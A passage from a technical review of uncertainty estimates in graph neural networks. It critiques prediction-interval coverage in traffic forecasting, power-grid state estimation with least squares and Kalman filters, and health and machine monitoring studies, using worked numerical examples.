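| SCALE without the split | 94.5% | 11.99 | 18.76 | 95.8% | 89.7 | 113.2 |
| SCALE without the smooth part | 94.7% | 13.22 | 20.14 | 90.0% | 70.2 | 152.7 |

Both graph methods clearly beat the basic one, but they perform similarly to each other. On METR-LA, SCALE's intervals are 4% narrower than CoRel's, but if errors were normal, SCALE's lower coverage alone would account for about three quarters of that difference. Their scores there differ by 1%, which is less than CoRel's variation between training runs. CoRel has the better score on PEMS04. SCALE has its clearest lead on PEMS08, another Californian dataset, where it scores 67.9 for 90% intervals, against 71.0 for CoRel. The ranking also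 depends on the forecaster. When a transformer replaces the graph forecaster, CoRel has slightly better 95% scores on both METR-LA and PEMS04.

The last row shows that without the smooth part, SCALE does worse than the basic method on PEMS04. Most of the useful information about the next error seems to be in what neighbouring sensors share.

### What the theorems cover

CoRel comes with a limit on how far its coverage can fall short:

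$$P(\text{outcome in interval}) \ge 1-\alpha-TV\left(P_\psi, P\right)$$

$P_\psi$ is the distribution that the learned quantiles describe, and $P$ is the true one. The total variation $TV$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The result follows because the learned distribution gives the interval a probability of $1-\alpha$ by construction, and the true probability can't differ from that by more than $TV$.

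The same limit holds for any model that outputs quantiles, whether or not it uses held-out errors. In the earlier hospital example, the model's predicted standard deviation was 5, but the true value was 15. The total variation between those two normal distributions is 0.48, so the limit guarantees 42% coverage for a 90% interval, and actual coverage is also about 42%. However, calculating the limit requires knowing the true distribution.

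Cini and colleagues state this limit for the whole network, but CoRel outputs separate quantiles for each sensor, so the argument holds for each sensor individually and does not establish joint coverage. They suggest monitoring coverage on validation data. This is sound advice only while conditions stay the same, as the smart-meter results show.

SCALE's theorem guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ with no error term, but it assumes that the local residuals are exchangeable given the smooth ones. The evidence for this assumption is that local residuals on METR-LA are less correlated between sensors than smooth residuals are. However, the theorem requires exchangeability across time steps, and residuals that are uncorrelated between sensors can still grow larger every rush hour. Exchangeability also can't hold exactly for consecutive twelve-step windows, because each window shares eleven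 steps with the next, and reordering the windows would break this overlap.

The proof has another gap. For the guarantee to hold under any shift in the smooth part, as the paper claims, the local residuals must stay exchangeable while the smooth parts keep their original order. The paper's definition is weaker because it reorders the smooth and local parts together. It allows, for example, local residuals with a standard deviation of 2 mph when the smooth part is small and 6 mph when it is large. If the calibration period contained only small smooth residuals and large ones then followed, a 90% region from ranked local errors would cover about 42% of outcomes.

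The appendix also treats the smooth part of the coming residual as fixed in constructing the final region, but that part is unknown when the forecast is issued. In the example with residuals of −10 and −6 mph, the smooth part is −8 mph, which is most of the error.

Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would not apply to the intervals in the table. It concerns a region built from one score for the whole network, which must contain the outcomes at every sensor and forecast step together. The measured coverage almost certainly refers to separate intervals, averaged over sensors and times. The basic method's separate intervals also reach about 95%, and they couldn't all hold at once that often unless the misses at 207 sensors nearly always coincided. The guarantee also doesn't cover SCALE's tested intervals because they come directly from a network trained on the pinball loss, and the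 paper describes no step that ranks held-out errors and corrects the output. A second theorem allows for imperfect separation and remaining dependence, but it subtracts two error terms that are as hard to calculate as CoRel's.

Part of the guarantee is easy to recover. After training CoRel or SCALE, an analyst can set aside another slice of data and compute, for each outcome $y$ and learned interval $[l,u]$,

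$$s = \max(l-y,\; y-u)$$

Each held-out outcome gets a score, which is its distance outside the predicted interval, or a negative number if it falls inside. Sorting the scores and moving both ends of the interval outward by the score at the 90% rank gives the basic coverage guarantee, assuming exchangeability. If that score is negative, the interval shrinks. Adjusting the rank online keeps long-run coverage close to 90% even when conditions change. The correction uses up data that could have gone into training. A week of METR-LA provides about 2,000 scores per sensor, which is plenty for average coverage, but only five weekday morning rush hours.

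## Uncertainty in graph-based state estimation

No one can measure a state estimator's error at a location without a meter, so the uncertainty of the estimate there has to come from a model of the meters and the network. Power engineers have worked on state estimation since the late 1960s. Their classical method supplies an uncertainty with every estimate, but several of the GNNs proposed to replace it do not.

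The nodes of a power grid are buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The edges are lines and transformers. The state is the size and phase angle (timing relative to the rest of the grid) of the voltage at every bus. Engineers usually give the size "per unit", where 1.00 is the nominal voltage.

### Weighted least squares

Let $x$ hold the unknown voltages and $z$ the meter readings. In the simplest case

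$$z = Hx + \varepsilon$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the voltages, and the errors $\varepsilon$ have covariance $\Sigma$. Weighted least squares picks the $x$ that minimises $(z-Hx)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-Hx)$, so precise meters count for more. The estimate and its covariance are

$$\hat x = \left(H^\top\Sigma^{-1}H\right)^{-1}H^\top\Sigma^{-1}z, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\hat x - x) = \left(H^\top\Sigma^{-1}H\right)^{-1}$$

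Suppose a line joins buses A and B. Voltage meters read 1.000 at A and 0.970 at B, each with a standard deviation of 0.010. A third meter, on the line, measures the difference A − B as 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The readings disagree slightly, and weighted least squares gives estimates of 0.996 for A and 0.974 for B. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0075, lower than the 0.010 of either voltage meter alone.

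The covariance depends only on the position and precision of the working meters, not on their readings $z$. An operator can therefore calculate how losing each meter would change it.

| Working meters | Standard deviation at A | Standard deviation at B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and the line | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| A and the line | 0.0100 | 0.0112 |
| A and B | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| A only | 0.0100 | No finite value |

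In the last row B is unobservable. The matrix $H^\top\Sigma^{-1}H$ has no inverse, and the method returns no estimate at all.

The covariance is accurate only if $H$ and $\Sigma$ are. If the meters' true errors are twice as large as their data sheets state, the calculated standard deviations are half what they should be. Many meters also record power, which depends nonlinearly on voltage. The software then has to iterate, and the covariance becomes an approximation around the final estimate.

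Distribution grids, which bring power to homes, rarely have enough meters for state estimation. *Deep Statistical Solver for Distribution System State Estimation* (Habib, Isufi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the classical method needs at least as many measurements as unknowns, and in practice about four measurements per bus. Operators fill the gaps with pseudomeasurements, which are often inaccurate guesses based on historical data.

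### Training a network on the solution

In *Robust and Fast Data-Driven Power System State Estimator Using Graph Neural Networks*, Kundacina, Cosovic and Vukobratovic (2022) wanted a faster way to estimate the state of power grids with phasor measurement units (PMUs), which record the size and angle of voltages and currents many times a second. Their GNN works on a factor graph with separate nodes for the unknown voltages and the measurements. Each measurement node holds a reading with its variance and covariance. If a meter fails, its nodes disappear, and extra links between the voltage nodes keep the graph connected.

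*Graph Neural Networks on Factor Graphs* (Kundacina, Cosovic and colleagues, 2023), the fuller version, trains the network on simulated readings, using the exact weighted least-squares solutions as the correct answers. The loss is the squared difference between the network's estimates and these solutions. Computing time grows linearly with the number of buses, instead of almost quadratically.

With 10 PMUs on a 30-bus test grid, the network's mean squared distance from the exact solution was $2.48\times10^{-6}$ at the lowest noise level, a root-mean-square distance of about 0.0016 per unit. A standard approximation that ignores correlations between measurement errors was much closer, at $1.87\times10^{-8}$. At the highest noise level, the network was closer than the approximation.

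These figures measure how closely the network reproduces the weighted least squares solution, which has errors of its own. If the exact solution has a standard deviation of 0.0075, as at bus A, and the network adds an independent copying error of 0.0016, the total is 0.0076. The 0.0016 therefore does not show how far the estimate may be from the true voltage. The training target included the estimate but not its covariance, so the network learned only the estimate.

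An operator could recover much of the missing information by computing the covariance once for each common meter configuration, storing it, and adding the copying error. This works because the covariance depends mainly on which meters are working. It fails when the covariance is not finite, which is also when the network's ability to return an answer looks most useful.

Kundacina and colleagues tested such a case by removing two neighbouring PMUs. The mean squared error rose to $3.45\times10^{-3}$. Guessing the training average everywhere would have scored about $2.7\times10^{-3}$, judging by the variances they give for the training voltages. Most buses were still estimated well, so the errors at the few affected ones must have been large. The output does not distinguish those buses from the rest. Kundacina and colleagues call the lack of uncertainty estimates an important limitation and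 propose adding the variance propagation and dropout of Munikoti and colleagues.

Habib and colleagues avoid solved examples altogether. Their network proposes a state $x$, the power-flow equations $h$ convert it into the readings it implies, and the loss is the classical objective itself:

$$\sum_k \frac{\left(z_k-h_k(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

They report that the method is up to 15 times faster and four times as accurate as weighted least squares. Training uses the meters' standard deviations $\sigma_k$ as weights, but the network again outputs a single state. If that output lies close to the minimum and the measurements determine the state, the covariance formula above would still give an approximate uncertainty after replacing $H$ with the slopes of $h$ at the estimate.

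### Grids with few phasor meters

Many utilities have PMUs at only a small share of their buses. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (Moshtagh, Azimian and colleagues, 2025) presents CGNN-SE, an estimator for this situation. It represents each unmetered bus with a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of normal distributions) fitted to voltages simulated from historical loads. For each metered bus, it uses the reading with zero variance.

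The first layer then replaces each distribution by an average. A unit in this layer outputs its input $X$ if positive and zero otherwise. For a normal input with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output is

$$E\left[\max(0,X)\right] = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. An input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives 0.40, and so does an input known to be exactly 0.40. Several units together might preserve some information about the spread, but the network's output is one voltage and one angle per bus, so training gives it no reason to estimate that spread.

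The table gives the average error in voltage size on two simulated grids.

| Estimator | 118 buses: metered | 118 buses: error | 2,000 buses: metered | 2,000 buses: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear least squares | 32 | 0.270% | 512 | 0.261% |
| Earlier graph network | 32 | 0.047% | 512 | 0.151% |
| CGNN-SE | 11 | 0.018% | 120 | 0.093% |

These errors are very small for so few meters, perhaps partly because the simulated voltages are easy to predict from the training data. On the smaller grid, CGNN-SE did better with 11 randomly placed PMUs (0.010% error) than with 32 selected ones (0.014%), so the extra readings can't have mattered much. If this explanation is right, the accuracy depends on future loads resembling the historical ones. Moshtagh and colleagues leave tests on real grids to future work.

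They also prove a bound on how much the model's output can change when a power line opens, and describe it as a bound on the estimation error. But opening a line also changes the true voltages, so an output that barely changes could be badly wrong. The bound therefore can't replace an uncertainty interval.

### Distribution grids with 1% of voltages measured

Za'ter and Hodge (2025), in *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks*, trained a GNN on simulated grids from the San Francisco Bay Area. During training, they hid a random share of the voltages, leaving 1% to 80% visible. Across twelve substations, the GNN's root-mean-square error averaged less than 0.01 per unit even when at most a fifth of the voltages were visible. Linear regression and random forests did much worse under the same conditions.

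The 1% refers to voltage readings only. The network also receives the active power at every node, and power largely determines how voltage falls along a line. The training loss uses the approximation

$$V_i^2 - V_j^2 \approx 2\left(R_{ij}P_{ij} + X_{ij}Q_{ij}\right)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the active and reactive power flowing from $i$ to $j$, and $R$ and $X$ are the line's resistance and reactance. With $R=X=0.02$, $P=0.3$ and $Q=0.1$, a voltage of 1.000 at one end implies 0.992 at the other. Someone who knew all the flows would need few voltmeters. In a real grid many of the power values would themselves be guesses, and their errors would add up along the feeder.

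This estimator gives no uncertainty estimates either. Suppose the lowest permitted voltage at a bus is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.96. If errors at that bus are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the true voltage has a 16% chance of being below the limit. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the chance is 31%. The operator can't determine which applies from the average error across substations.

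The training procedure would make this fairly easy to fix. The simulator supplies the true voltage at every hidden node, and a flag in the input marks which nodes have readings. A readout that predicts both a mean and a variance could therefore learn how errors grow as meters are removed. Conformal prediction could then correct the intervals, but its guarantee would hold only for simulated data. On a real grid, as on a road network, held-out errors could be measured only where there are meters.

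A model's uncertainty estimates can be wrong. When Vieira and colleagues tested an ensemble on unmeasured road speeds, its variances were far too small.

### The Kalman filter

The estimators so far start afresh with every set of readings. A Kalman filter also uses the previous estimate, and it carries a variance forward along with it. First it predicts the new state and its covariance:

$$x^- = F\,x^+_{\text{old}}, \qquad P^- = F\,P^+_{\text{old}}F^\top + Q$$

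$F$ describes how the state normally changes from one step to the next, and $Q$ is the covariance of the unpredictable part of the change. When readings $z$ arrive, the filter corrects the prediction:

$$K = P^-H^\top\left(HP^-H^\top+\Sigma\right)^{-1}, \qquad x^+ = x^- + K\left(z-Hx^-\right)$$

$$P^+ = (I-KH)\,P^-(I-KH)^\top + K\Sigma K^\top$$

The gain $K$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the readings.

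Suppose the filter predicts a voltage of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a meter whose error has a standard deviation of 0.01 reads 0.97. The gain is $0.0004/(0.0004+0.0001)=0.8$. The new estimate is $1.00-0.8\times0.03=0.976$. Its variance is $0.2^2\times0.0004+0.8^2\times0.0001=0.00008$, so its standard deviation is about 0.009.

If the reading is lost, the estimate is not corrected and its standard deviation stays at 0.02. If the voltage then drifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, five more steps without a reading raise the estimate's standard deviation to 0.03.

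A reading also improves the estimates at other nodes. Suppose a neighbouring bus without a meter has the same prediction and standard deviation, and the two prediction errors have a correlation of 0.5. The gain for the neighbour is $0.0002/0.0005=0.4$, so its estimate moves to 0.988 and its standard deviation falls from 0.020 to 0.018.

### Learned models inside the filter

The classical filter requires $F$ and $H$, which nobody knows exactly for a road network or a drainage system. *Graph Kalman Filters* (Alippi and Zambon, 2023) learns both. One graph network predicts the next state and another converts the state into expected readings. Training minimises the squared error of the predicted readings. At each step, the method linearises both networks around the current estimate and uses their Jacobians as $F$ and $H$. The gain and covariance then follow from the usual formulas, so the filtering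 step stays fully probabilistic.

Alippi and Zambon tested the correction step on two synthetic datasets. On the linear one, it cut the true model's squared prediction error from 0.384 to 0.271, close to the 0.264 that noise makes unavoidable. For a general graph network trained on the data, it cut the error from 0.389 to 0.336 on the linear dataset and from 0.434 to 0.407 on the nonlinear one.

Alippi and Zambon gave the filter the true noise levels and scored only its predictions. The covariance formula accounts for system and measurement noise but not for errors in the learned networks. The trained network's error of 0.336 is 24% above the true model's, so a filter that accounts only for known noise would understate its uncertainty. A simple check, which they don't report, is to divide each squared prediction error by the variance the filter predicted for it. The average should be close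 to 1.

*GKNet* (Sabbaqi, Taormina and Isufi, 2025) learns more of the Kalman filter. In its model, a hidden state spreads through the graph like heat, with random disturbances on each edge. A classical version fits the size of these disturbances by maximum likelihood and runs an ordinary Kalman filter, but its computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes. GKNet replaces the Kalman gain with a graph filter that has a few coefficients, which a recurrent network sets at each time step. Graph neural networks map readings to the hidden state and back.

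On METR-LA, GKNet had lower normalised errors than DCRNN at 15 minutes (0.239 compared with 0.251) and 60 minutes (0.265 compared with 0.267). Its advantage was clearer with little data. In a simulated stormwater network in Utrecht, with water levels known at only 20% of junctions, GKNet had an error of 0.33 after tuning, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary GNN. When water levels were known at every junction, the ordinary GNN had the lower error, at 0.07 compared with 0.13.

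GKNet still carries a covariance forward, but it is questionable for two reasons. The first is that the update formula, $P^+=(I-K)P^-$, is correct only for the optimal gain. In the voltage example the optimal gain is 0.8. If a network learned 0.95 instead, the formula would give a standard deviation of 0.0045, when the true value would be 0.0096.

The other reason is the loss, which is

$$\|y_t-\hat y_t\|^2 + \lambda\, e_t^\top Q^{-1}e_t$$

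where $e_t$ is the state's departure from heat-like spreading and $Q$ comes from the learned edge disturbances. With the rest of the model held fixed, larger disturbances always lower the second term. The likelihood in the classical version contains $\log|Q|$, which penalises this, just as the $\log\sigma^2$ term does in the normal loss for a mean and variance. GKNet's loss omits it. Sabbaqi and colleagues report normalised errors only, so whether the variances are calibrated remains untested.

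### Missing and faulty readings

The classical covariance grows when readings are missing, but a learned estimator's intervals widen only if its training included gaps and its input marks them. In the Utrecht results, GKNet's error was 2.5 times as large with 20% of junctions visible as with all of them, and the ordinary GNN's was ten times as large. If errors are normal, 90% intervals calibrated with every sensor working would cover about 48% of outcomes for GKNet and about 13% for the ordinary GNN when only 20% of junctions are visible. Calibrating separately for different numbers of working sensors would avoid this.

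In tests of PMU failures, Moshtagh and colleagues found that errors rose with the first failure and then almost levelled off. This is reassuring about accuracy, but they reported no uncertainty to compare with the errors. One encouraging case comes from traffic forecasting, where Li, Knoop and van Lint found apparent detector failures through disagreement between their networks.

A wrong reading is harder to handle than a missing one because neither classical covariance reflects the error. If the meter in the Kalman example reads 0.90, the estimate drops to 0.92, but the standard deviation is still 0.009. Detecting the problem requires a separate check of the difference between the reading and the prediction. Here the difference is 0.10, and its expected standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.0005}=0.022$. A difference of 4.5 standard deviations almost certainly indicates a fault or a sudden change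 in the grid.

Kundacina and colleagues replaced one reading in each test case with a random value, and measured the mean squared distance from the clean solution.

| Method | Moderate outliers | Extreme outliers |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 0.0095 | 1,600 |
| GNN with bounded units | 0.0069 | 0.024 |
| GNN trained with outliers | 0.0000044 | 0.0000080 |
| Weighted least squares | 0.0014 | 0.14 |

Training on outliers worked extremely well here, but the same random process generated the training and test outliers, and weighted least squares ran without its usual bad-data checks.

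CGNN-SE compares every reading with the mean and spread of normal readings and replaces unusual ones with the mean. This kept errors low when the researchers corrupted 10% to 50% of the inputs. But a real emergency also produces unusual readings, and the check would replace those too. Since the model gives metered buses zero variance, it would apparently treat the replacement values as exact. An estimator that reports uncertainty should instead treat a rejected reading as missing and widen the interval.

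### Falsified readings

Checks on individual readings work because random faults are rarely consistent with the rest of the data, but deliberate changes can be. In the two-bus example, if both voltage readings are 0.03 too high, their difference is unchanged and still matches the line meter. Weighted least squares then returns voltages that are 0.03 too high, with the same residuals and covariance as before.

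Calibration on clean data doesn't help against false readings. The conformal guarantee requires the next error to be exchangeable with the held-out errors, and someone who chooses the reading also influences the error. If a false reading in the earlier Kalman example always lies 0.043 below the prediction, it is just inside the range that a 95% check accepts, so the check never raises an alarm. The estimate is then 0.034 below the prediction, and the 90% interval, which extends 0.015 to either side of the estimate, contains the true voltage only about 16% of the time.

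Adjusting the intervals online may not reveal that a falsified meter has reduced their coverage, because the adjustment needs true outcomes. If that meter also supplies the recorded outcomes, measured coverage can stay at 90% while real coverage falls far below that.

Za'ter and Hodge simulated attacks by adding noise and bias to at most 6% of the voltage and power measurements. Errors rose for every method, but their method remained the most accurate. But they chose the affected measurements at random, so the test resembles scattered faults more than a coordinated attack. They describe the result as an upper bound on resilience.

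Protection against false meters requires an assumption about how many could be false. With three meters in the two-bus example, an operator could compute the estimate for bus B three times, leaving out a different meter each time, and report a range that includes all three 95% intervals. If one meter is false, the interval computed without it keeps its coverage. The combined range runs from 0.950 to 1.002, about 1.8 times as wide as the ordinary interval. It offers no protection if two of the three meters are false.

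## Prediction intervals in health monitoring

Health monitoring involves forecasting a measurement of a population, a patient or a machine and deciding whether the forecast calls for action. Researchers have built GNNs for all three, with nodes that range from counties to bolts. Some tested their prediction intervals over several years of data, and others didn't measure coverage.

### Visits to healthcare facilities

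*HealthMamba* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts daily visits to healthcare facilities in California, New York, Texas and Florida. Each node is a county, with separate counts of visits to outpatient clinics, hospitals, nursing homes and social-assistance providers. Health agencies could use next-day forecasts to send staff and supplies where they are needed, and week-ahead forecasts to plan staffing.

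The model reads seven days of visits along with demographic and weather data. It combines message passing with Mamba, a sequence model that carries a compressed memory from step to step. Three modules estimate uncertainty. One outputs quantiles and trains on the pinball loss. Another outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The third keeps dropout on during forecasting and measures how much the forecasts vary across repeated passes.

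The dropout module uses an unusual loss, the variance between its passes. Yu and colleagues want the passes to agree when the model is confident, but this loss also rewards agreement on inputs where the passes should differ. The module may therefore understate the epistemic uncertainty it is meant to measure.

After training, the method moves both ends of each quantile interval outward by a margin $c$ calculated from held-out data. This is close to the conformal correction for quantile intervals, except that it can't narrow an interval that is too wide. The table gives results, in visits, for 90% intervals three days ahead.

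| State | Average error | Width | Interval score | Best competing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 9.2 | 31.0 | 75.0 | 77.2 |
| New York | 3.9 | 14.1 | 29.4 | 30.0 |
| Texas | 6.3 | 24.0 | 58.9 | 60.2 |
| Florida | 55.0 | 255.2 | 420.9 | 436.1 |

HealthMamba had the best score in every state, by 2.0% to 3.5%, but its misses were large. In California, penalties for misses make up 59% of the score, compared with 20% for ideal intervals when errors are normally distributed. Since at least 90% of outcomes fell inside the intervals, those outside must have missed by an average of at least 22 visits. An agency that plans for the upper end of the interval should expect visits to exceed it occasionally, by much more than the interval suggests.

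Yu and colleagues report only whether coverage reached 90%, so readers can't tell how far above or below that threshold a model was. In Texas, a plain Mamba model passed at one day ahead, failed at three and passed at seven, which suggests that its coverage was near 90% throughout. The interval scores are more informative. Removing the quantile, normal or dropout module raised the California score from 75.0 to 80.1, 85.3 or 90.2, respectively. Point errors rose too, so the modules seem to improve the point forecasts as well as the intervals.

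The evidence about emergencies is weaker. Plots show the model following the drop in Los Angeles visits during the March 2020 lockdown and the surge in Texas during Hurricane Hanna that July. The data run from January 2019 to April 2022, and 80% of them were used for training. Both events fall in the training period if the split was chronological, and if it was random, the training data almost certainly included neighbouring days of the same events. Either way, the plots don't test how the intervals would behave in an emergency unlike those in the training data.

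### Influenza and COVID-19

An older study, *Predicting regional influenza epidemics with uncertainty estimation using commuting data in Japan* (Murayama, Shimizu and colleagues, 2021), covers more than one epidemic season. It forecasts weekly patient numbers in Japan's 47 prefectures, one to five weeks ahead, to help authorities plan vaccine supplies and staffing. Each prefecture is a node, and each edge is weighted by the number of commuters, divided by the largest flow, the 270,000 people who travel from Kanagawa to Tokyo. Replacing the commuter numbers with a map of which prefectures share a border raised errors five weeks ahead by 19% to 61%, depending on the season.

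The 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus $1.96\,\eta$, where

$$\eta^2 = V_{\text{dropout}} + \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w}\left(y_w-\hat y_w\right)^2$$

The first term is the variance between dropout passes. The second averages the squared residuals from $W$ weeks around the same time of year in the preceding season. An earlier method used residuals from the whole year, which made the intervals too wide in summer, when there is hardly any flu. With $W=5$, the average width of the intervals for forecasts two weeks ahead fell from 1,473 to 1,017 patients, while coverage fell only from 90.1% to 89.1%.

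Both methods missed about twice as many outcomes as a 95% interval should, partly because the standard deviation was estimated from only five residuals. Even if the residuals were independent and normal, this estimate would sometimes be much too small, and intervals of ±1.96 times the estimate would cover only about 89% of outcomes. Multiplying by 2.57 instead would restore 95% coverage in that case.

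A larger multiplier wouldn't help with a season unlike the last one. Every model in the comparison forecast too few patients at the 2018 peak and too many in 2020. The yearly average also includes the quiet months, so coverage may be lower than that average in winter, when hospitals most need the forecast.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provided a harder test, because teams submitted their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. Coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Most of the Hub's models were not GNNs, so this is only indirect evidence about GNNs. But a GNN trained on past waves also has to detect a new one from its first few weeks, and none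 of the graph studies here shows that it can.

### Air quality

*Probabilistic Deep Learning to Quantify Uncertainty in Air Quality Forecasting* (Murad, Kraemer and colleagues, 2021) compares how well several networks forecast fine and coarse particles in Trondheim, Norway, over the next 24 hours. One is a GNN that uses the city's four monitoring stations as nodes and learns the edges from the data. The city must decide whether to act, for example by cleaning dust from the streets, before pollution passes a limit.

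All the networks output a mean and a variance. The GNN also made 1,000 dropout passes per forecast, with half of its units switched off each time. The researchers trained the networks on data from 2019 and tested them on data from January 2020. The table shows results averaged over the four stations and both particle sizes. The nominal level of the prediction intervals was apparently 95%.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest and highest | Average width (µg/m³) |
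|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 93% | 90%, 99% | 19.8 |
| GNN with dropout | 79% | 68%, 88% | 12.3 |
| Averaged weights with sampling (SWAG) | 77% | 71%, 82% | 13.8 |
| Recurrent network with dropout | 72% | 56%, 88% | 12.7 |
| Ensemble of ten | 70% | 57%, 77% | 10.6 |
| Ordinary network with dropout | 67% | 55%, 72% | 9.9 |

In the 2021 traffic benchmark, dropout intervals were too narrow because they left out the noise. Murad and colleagues' intervals include the noise but are still too narrow, possibly because the noise outputs fitted the training year too closely. Murad and colleagues don't describe any rescaling on held-out data.

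Rescaling the intervals could change the ranking. If errors were normal, widening the GNN's intervals by about 43% would raise their coverage to the Bayesian network's 93%, at a width of about 18 µg/m³. Multiplying the widths by a single number might therefore work as well as using a Bayesian network, which has twice as many parameters as an ordinary network of the same size and takes longer to train. One January of data is too little to settle this, because a spell of still, cold air can raise pollution at all four stations for days.

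### A simulated patient

The evidence for individual patients is much more limited. Barbiero, Viñas Torné and Lió (2021), in *Graph Representation Forecasting of Patient's Medical Conditions*, built a digital twin, a computer model meant to mirror one person's body. Its nodes are physiological variables, such as blood pressure in a heart chamber, and its edges follow the equations that link them. In the main example, a doctor must choose a daily dose of a blood-pressure drug for an elderly woman with hypertension and diabetes.

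The twin forecasts one step ahead with dropout on, adds that forecast to its inputs, and forecasts the next step. Continuing this way gives one possible trajectory. The researchers repeat the process with different units switched off and draw a 95% band from the resulting trajectories.

The woman is a simulated patient. All 5,000 series, including the 1,000 in the test set, came from a simulation based on differential equations. The band therefore reflects how uncertain the network is about reproducing the simulation, but not how far a real patient's body may depart from those equations, which is what the doctor needs to know. Barbiero and colleagues give no coverage figure, even for the simulated patients, and they call the lack of real patient data the key limitation.

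The study did not include a prospective clinical test, in which doctors would record forecasts for real patients before the outcomes are known. It used past data, as did the flu, air-quality and facility-visit studies. Until someone runs a prospective test, the twin's prediction intervals are not a sound basis for choosing a dose.

### Remaining life of bearings

Machines are easier to test because engineers can run them until they break. *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Engineered Systems Operating under Uncertainty* (Mylonas and Chatzi, 2021) forecasts how long a ball bearing will last, so that an operator can replace it in time. The graph describes a single machine. Each node is a 0.1-second vibration recording, and edges run from earlier recordings to later ones. This lets the network handle recordings made at irregular intervals, which an ordinary recurrent network can't do directly.

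The network outputs a gamma distribution for the remaining life $x$, with density

$$f(x) = \frac{\beta^\alpha}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,x^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta x}$$

If a bearing's remaining life follows a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$ and rate $\beta$, its mean is $\alpha/\beta$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\alpha}/\beta$. With $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=0.1$ per hour, for example, the mean is 40 hours and the standard deviation is 20 hours. The 5% quantile is 13.7 hours, so an operator who accepts a 5% risk of failure should replace the bearing by then. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put that quantile at 7.1 hours and give a 2.3% probability that the remaining life is negative.

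The real data come from 17 bearings, run to failure under three combinations of speed and load. Each bearing supplies many recordings but fails only once, so having many recordings doesn't make up for having few failures. Even if an engineer used all 17 bearings for conformal calibration and none for training, a finite interval could guarantee at most $17/18$, or 94.4%, coverage. Mylonas and Chatzi tested on whole bearings held out of training, which is the right way to split such data but leaves even fewer failures for checking the distribution.

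### Sixty bolts and nineteen levels

*Physics-Informed Multi-Fidelity Graph Learning for Sequence-Aware Residual Bolt Preload Prediction* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies a flange, a ring that 60 bolts clamp against a seal. Tightening a bolt reduces the force in an already tightened neighbour by about 5% of the newly tightened bolt's force. The final forces therefore depend on the tightening order, and uneven forces can cause a leak. In the graph, each bolt is a node with an edge to every bolt tightened before it. An assembly engineer could use forecasts of the final forces to choose a tightening order or decide which joints to inspect.

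The researchers trained the network on calculated forces and froze it. They then used repeated ultrasonic measurements to train a small extra output that predicts a mean and a variance for each bolt. On 162 test cases, the 95% intervals covered 93.9% of outcomes, which looks very close to the target.

However, Wang and colleagues also checked coverage at 19 nominal levels, from 5% to 95%, and found it was off by an average of 10.8 percentage points. At the 95% level it was off by only 1.1 points, so the average error at the other 18 levels must have been 11.3 points.

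A predicted distribution of the wrong shape can have correct coverage at one level and still be badly calibrated overall. Suppose a model predicts normal errors but the true errors follow a Laplace distribution. If the scale is set so that the 95% interval covers exactly 95% of outcomes, the 50% interval covers 64%, and the average gap over the same 19 levels is 9.8 points. The flange errors may have a different shape.

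An engineer who wants the value that a bolt's force has a one-in-four chance of falling below needs the lower end of the 50% interval. The 93.9% figure doesn't show whether that limit is accurate. A study should either report coverage at the level that users will act on or show the whole reliability diagram.

The test data behind the 93.9% coverage were also not fully independent of the training data. The 1,620 cases include rotated versions of the same tightening sequences, and a random split put related versions in both sets. The researchers also used the test cases to choose the network. A four-layer network had a lower error than the three-layer one, 140 newtons compared with 171, but its 95% intervals covered only 90.0%. Choosing a model partly for its coverage makes that coverage look better than it would on new data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results development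 metrics.

The 171-newton error isn't comparable with the intervals either, because it is measured against calculated forces. The reported likelihood for the ultrasonic measurements implies a typical predicted standard deviation of about 4,200 newtons, or 1,700 if the likelihood includes the usual constant. A 95% interval would therefore be somewhere between 6,500 and 16,000 newtons wide, for bolts that carry 50,000 to 60,000 newtons. It reflects only the scatter in measurements of this one flange, not the variation that a different seal or flange size could introduce.

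### Groups that the average hides

Conditional coverage matters especially in health care, where the same group may receive the bad intervals every time. The HealthMamba comparison has an example. The plain Mamba model reached 90% coverage for California as a whole, but fell short for nursing homes and for social assistance. (The results by facility type appear to be for California, because the competitors' errors by type average exactly to their state totals. HealthMamba's own errors average 8.9 visits instead of the reported 9.2, so one of its figures must be wrong or come from another run.)

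An agency that checked only the state figure would have missed the problem in nursing homes. HealthMamba passed for all four facility types, but its recalibration uses one margin $c$ for all of them, so that step doesn't ensure that it will pass for each. A separate margin for each type would be more reliable here, since every county supplies data on all four.

Separate margins are harder to fit when the groups consist of patients. Suppose a hospital checks its 90% intervals on 40 patients with kidney disease, using one outcome from each. If the true coverage is 90%, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, so a result of 82% would not be surprising. Measuring coverage to within 3 points takes about 385 patients.

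Even when a glucose monitor produces hundreds of readings a day, the prediction intervals may miss a patient's actual glucose levels for hours at a time if the patient responds unusually to insulin. A test should therefore report how many patients had poor coverage, as well as the coverage across all readings.

### Missed events and false alarms

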